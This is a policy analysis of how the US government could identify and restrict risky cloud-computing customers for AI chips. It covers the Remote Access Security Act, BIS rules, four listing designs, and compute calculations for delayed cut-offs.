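Unlike the rule, the bill would give BIS a power over remote access itself that would not depend on an export or a change of use abroad. BIS might therefore be able to apply it to data centers in the United States and to a particular customer of any of them. But if the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

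## Could the government keep a list of risky cloud customers?

Even if Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, BIS will still have to decide how to use it against a particular customer. The November 2026 rule has companies sort customers mainly by nationality and how much computing power they rent. With a list, the government could tell cloud companies which customers it considers dangerous, including small customers and those with no link to a Country Group D:5 country.

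BIS can't simply extend the Entity List to cloud customers. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) describes the agency's listing power as covering exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items. That usually leaves out renting them through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap, though perhaps not completely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

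Cloud companies would also have to change how they work, because they built their compliance systems on BIS's old view of renting (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The government could publish the names of barred customers, notify chosen providers privately, publish the names of approved customers, or name customers in response to providers' reports. All four designs would have to account for the differences between renting out a chip and shipping it.

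### What renting changes

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) compared selling chips with renting them out. Unlike a seller, a cloud provider can check a customer's identity repeatedly, see how much computing power the customer uses, and reduce or end the service at any time.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls cutting off an account "highly feasible" because providers already control their hardware physically and through software. A provider can also take a milder step, such as limiting the customer's computing power while someone investigates. But cutting off a customer doesn't undo what it has already done, so it keeps any model it has trained and downloaded.

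Providers know much more about how much computing a customer does than about who the customer is. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of the information that identifies them, such as names, billing addresses and the internet addresses they connect from. They can hardly alter the billing records, which show how many chips they rented and for how long. They can disguise patterns in power use and network traffic, but this would probably slow their computing. Providers generally don't look at customers' code or data.

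A cloud customer can also take on a new identity more easily than a buyer of servers, who needs somewhere to receive them. Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open a small account in minutes. But Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. A customer could avoid negotiating by renting 100 chips from each of eight providers, but it would struggle to use them together on one large training run because that requires fast connections between the chips.

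Resale makes the customer harder to identify. If a provider rents capacity to a reseller, which rents it to somebody else, the provider's own customer records show only the reseller. Legal 500 adds that customers may share computing resources and that work may move between connected sites. Katten advises data centers to prohibit resale to restricted customers in their contracts and to reserve the right to audit customers and suspend service. Without such terms, a provider might have trouble enforcing a government list against a customer's customer, even if it recognized the name.

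### What a delay costs

Listing a risky customer stops a shipment of goods only if the listing comes before delivery. If the customer is renting chips, a late listing still stops any further use, so each day of delay gives the customer one more day to use them.

Suppose that a customer rents 750 H100s, just under the threshold in § 744.24, and that the government takes 17 months to name it. That is how long BIS took to list Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped selling to it. With an average of 730.5 hours in a month, the customer gets:

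750 chips × 17 months × 730.5 hours = 9.3 million GPU-hours

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If the customer's work achieves 40% of that speed, the total is:

9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

Heim and Egan also assumed 40% in similar calculations. The result further assumes that all 750 chips run without interruption. It illustrates the possible effect of a delay and is not an estimate of what Megaspeed did. Megaspeed was itself a cloud company, and its case mostly concerned hardware it bought.

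| Time before the cut-off | GPU-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18,000 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 30 days | 540,000 | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 90 days | 1.6 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 17 months | 9.3 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The 17-month total is about 13% of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training a model. The customer probably couldn't use all of it to train one model. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that developers may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run needs, because they also experiment and refine. On that basis, the largest model the customer could train would take roughly 3 to 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

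At $5 per GPU-hour, the price Heim and Egan used in 2023, the customer would pay about $47 million. It could change its name cheaply, but somebody would still have to make those payments, and investigators could try to trace them.

The same customer could rent 750 chips at each of four unlinked data centers without exceeding the threshold at any of them. It would get about 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations in total over 17 months.

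### Four ways to name customers

| Design | Who holds the evidence | What the provider does on a match | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of barred customers | The government | Refuses service or applies for a license | The customer rents under another name |
| Private notices to chosen providers | The government | The same, if it has received the notice | The customer moves to another provider |
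| List of approved customers | The applicant, which must convince the government | Serves the customer, and refuses others unless it gets a license | Harmless newcomers wait, and approved customers resell |
| Providers report and the government names | Both | Follows the government's order to pause or stop service | Customers stay below the reporting level, or the government doesn't act |

### A public list of barred customers

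Researchers began to discuss naming cloud customers as an alternative to excluding a whole country. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, the first part of a series by researchers at CSET and the Center for a New American Security. The paper advised against restricting cloud access for everyone in China because doing so did not appear feasible and might do harm. In the second part, CSET suggested that policies aimed at "specific problematic actors" might be more practical.

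Heim and Egan proposed such a policy to BIS in December 2023. It would stop US cloud companies from providing very large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List. They opposed restricting whole countries at that stage, because US companies could lose business and China would have more reason to build its own capacity. They argued that the government could wait until it found a serious risk before widening the restriction, because providers can cut off access quickly. But the government would also have to act quickly, and the 13-month halt in listings shows that it may not.

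CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a response to BIS's October 2023 chip rules, was more skeptical. It judged that restricting cloud access probably had minimal benefit while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world remained small. It also said restrictions could push customers to foreign providers and leave the US government knowing less about Chinese AI. In May 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026) argued that if the US kept restricting China's access to leading AI, it would eventually have to restrict the cloud in some way. BIS restricted cloud access six months later, but by nationality instead of by naming customers.

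Under a public list, the provider would check the names of new and existing customers. If an existing customer appeared on the list, BIS would have to decide whether the customer could retrieve its data, and whether the provider could keep a service running for a few days if a hospital depended on it. These questions rarely come up with goods. A false match would also do more immediate harm than the late delivery it causes with goods, because wrongly closing an account can shut down a business that is already running.

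Evasion would be the greater weakness, because a provider that accepts any name a customer gives can't usefully check those names against a list. CSET pointed out that US law did not require cloud providers to collect their customers' identity or location, and concluded that controls on cloud services would probably be ineffective until it did. BIS's new rule has partly changed this, but only for data centers abroad.

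### Private notices to chosen providers

BIS already uses "is informed" notices outside export control. The connected vehicle rules in the eCFR let BIS tell car manufacturers and importers of vehicle communications hardware that they need a specific authorization because an activity "could constitute a prohibited transaction". As with its export notices, BIS can write to companies individually or publish a notice for a larger group. Only the Under Secretary or an official the Under Secretary designates can give or direct an individual notice.

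Two features of the vehicle rules would be useful for the cloud. First, "could" is a low threshold, so BIS can act before it has proof. Second, the rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. A similar notice for cloud companies would therefore not depend on treating computing power as an export. The exemption from judicial review in the 2018 export control law would not cover it either, so a named customer might have a better chance than Changji did of getting a judge to examine the evidence.

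The precedent isn't exact, because a notice to a car manufacturer concerns its own imports or sales of vehicles and parts, while a notice to a cloud provider would concern the conduct of a customer the provider may know little about.

The Biden administration came closer to a cloud version with a rule it proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required US cloud companies to find out whether foreign customers were training AI models in American data centers, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*. Heim and colleagues explain that the government could also have ordered a provider to limit or prohibit access for an account or a whole jurisdiction. But it could have done so only in response to foreign customers with a demonstrated pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The risk that a customer would misuse a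 model later would not have been enough.

A private notice is useful when the government can't publish its evidence. An informant might reveal that a company renting chips in Virginia belongs to a foreign weapons laboratory. BIS could give the provider the customer's name without disclosing the source. The customer would still realize something was wrong when its service stopped. If investigators wanted to watch the customer for longer, they might ask the provider to keep the account running for a while.

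BIS would also have to know which providers to notify. It could write to the largest ones, but the customer might already have an account with a small company or a reseller. Sending the name to hundreds of providers would make it hard to keep secret.

BIS could perhaps use a technique called private set intersection to compare a secret list with cloud providers' customer records. The technique lets two parties find the names that appear in both of their databases without showing each other the rest. Heim and Egan suggested that cloud companies use it to detect customers who split their work between providers. BIS's comparison would find only matching names, so it would miss a new shell company unless BIS already knew about it.

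### A list of approved customers

With an approved list, a customer gains nothing by changing its name, because a company that isn't on the list can't get service without a license. BIS has tried this approach in the United Arab Emirates.

Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes a rule that BIS published in July 2026. Suppliers still need a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies and eight US companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. It also includes the Emirati technology companies G42 and Core42, but only for 270 days. After that they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on.

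Other companies in the UAE can apply. BIS considers US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. It consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to review the request. The applicant must supply much of the evidence itself, unlike a company on the Entity List, which may never see the evidence against it.

BIS can limit what an approval covers, and approval doesn't override the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744. For example, G42 can receive chips without a license, but it would still need a license to rent more computing power to a Chinese company than § 744.24 allows. An approved list for cloud customers would need a similar limit, because an approved company could otherwise resell its capacity to anyone. The provider would also have to guard against stolen accounts, since an intruder would have the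 approved customer's access.

A list of approved customers would burden companies that have done nothing wrong but aren't yet on it. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, manufacturers and packagers need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers headquartered in Israel, among other countries, can't qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight expects them to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A young AI company might lose its funding or staff while waiting for approval to rent chips.

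Nobody could approve every cloud customer in the world. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either very little computing power or enormous amounts, so a list of only the largest users might be manageable. The list would be much longer if it covered every customer above the threshold in § 744.24, which four of Nvidia's newer racks exceed. BIS also created the Data Center Validated End-User program to approve data centers themselves, but abolished it in November 2026 with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

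### Reports from providers, names from the government

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal combines the two kinds of judgment. It draws on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity to the government.

A cloud provider would identify each very large customer and the people who ultimately own or control it, verify the information and keep records. It would report customers who fit the government's "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than developers typically need for leading models. The government could then order the provider to pause or stop the service. Companies on the Entity List would need a license for computing power above the threshold.

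The Singapore front company could rent chips instead of buying servers, asking one provider for 400 H100s and another for 350. Both providers would check the share register and find a Singaporean owner, so neither would have grounds to refuse. But both would notice that the source of the money is unclear and report it. BIS has intelligence about the company's hidden Chinese parent, which the providers lack, but it would learn about the accounts only from their reports. It could then put the reports together and order both providers to stop.

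The example works only if providers have to report customers of this size. Egan and Heim first proposed a threshold of about the computing power used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In their later comment to BIS, they supported 10²⁶ operations. They wanted providers to receive an automatic warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and again at 80%. A customer running 750 H100s at the speed assumed above would take more than five years to reach the first warning.

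A high threshold spares ordinary customers and keeps costs down, but it would miss the customer in the delay calculation. Heim and Egan also wanted BIS to watch smaller users by collecting regional totals from US providers every six months. Those totals might reveal a trend, but BIS couldn't tell from them which company to name.

Customers would also try to stay below whatever threshold the government chose. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as "structuring". A cloud customer can similarly split its work between accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track how fast a customer can compute as well as its total computing, because a customer who moves between providers may never reach the government's threshold for the total at any of them.

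A lower threshold would produce more false alarms. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy from technical data about how they ran. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a test for dangerous customers were equally accurate, and five of a provider's 1,000 large customers were dangerous. The test would flag about five dangerous customers and 50 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads an official to look more closely, but not if flagged accounts are closed.

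Providers might not report much at first. Egan and Heim write that US regulators failed to enforce the bank reporting rules for more than a decade and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they own AI developers or have close financial ties to them. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower program for such cases.

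The idea has had support from both parties. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 response in Issues in Science and Technology to another such proposal, notes that the Trump and Biden administrations had both proposed customer checks, and still calls on the government to adopt them. In late 2023, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security said that identity checks above a usage threshold were "almost certainly a good idea", if only to show the government how large the problem was (Baksh, 2023, *Lawmakers hear support for expanding authority to control China’s access*).

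### Who should make the judgment?

The best reason for the government to name customers is that it has intelligence a cloud provider can't gather. But the government's knowledge has limits too. CSET wrote that it is "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese company is purely commercial, partly because of China's policy of linking its military and civilian industries. A list could therefore include almost every Chinese company or hardly any, depending on how much certainty officials required before naming one.

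Another advantage of a government list is that it would bind every provider US rules can reach. If each provider decides for itself, a customer one company rejects can go to a less careful competitor, and the careful company loses the revenue. However, CSET noted in 2023 that foreign cloud companies could escape controls on US persons by removing Americans from their sales and support teams.

BIS now has more influence over foreign providers because they need American chips. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements for chips. These threats might persuade governments to make their cloud companies follow an American list, but they might also encourage them to look for chips elsewhere.

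Government decisions should also be more accountable. An official list has a legal standard and a procedure for removal, however weak, while a cloud company can often reject a customer under its terms of service without explaining why. But this advantage largely disappears if the government acts through secret notices, because the customer may not know that an agency was responsible.

One argument for leaving the decision to providers is that they can act quickly. A provider that sees suspicious activity can suspend an account that day, without waiting for a committee or a trade negotiation. It also has the usage data, so it can notice a dangerous customer who isn't on a government list because no agency has heard of them.

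Still, a provider that can act within a day may choose not to. A customer that pays $47 million is worth keeping, and the evidence against it may be ambiguous. The provider usually can't see what the customer is computing, so it may have trouble telling a weapons project from a drug company's research. Reporting the customer costs the provider much less than rejecting it, so a duty to report is easier to enforce than a duty to judge customers correctly.

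For these reasons, the mixed design looks better than the other three, provided that it covers customers using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Providers would look for suspicious customers and could pause service briefly, while the government would decide which customers all providers must restrict. The government could use a private notice for the first few days, while officials checked whether the customer had accounts elsewhere, and then list the customer publicly unless that would expose a source. It would also need a deadline for each pause, because an innocent customer could otherwise lose service for months waiting for a decision.

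BIS's new rule contains only part of this. It requires chip suppliers to get records of a data center's customer checks, but it does not require reports of suspicious customers as they appear. Someone would also have to read those reports, and Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department, which they compared to the Treasury's financial crimes office. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to that office, including money for 350 staff. A cloud unit would receive far fewer reports than an office that monitors the whole banking system, but its workload would grow quickly if the government set the threshold low enough to catch a customer with 750 chips.
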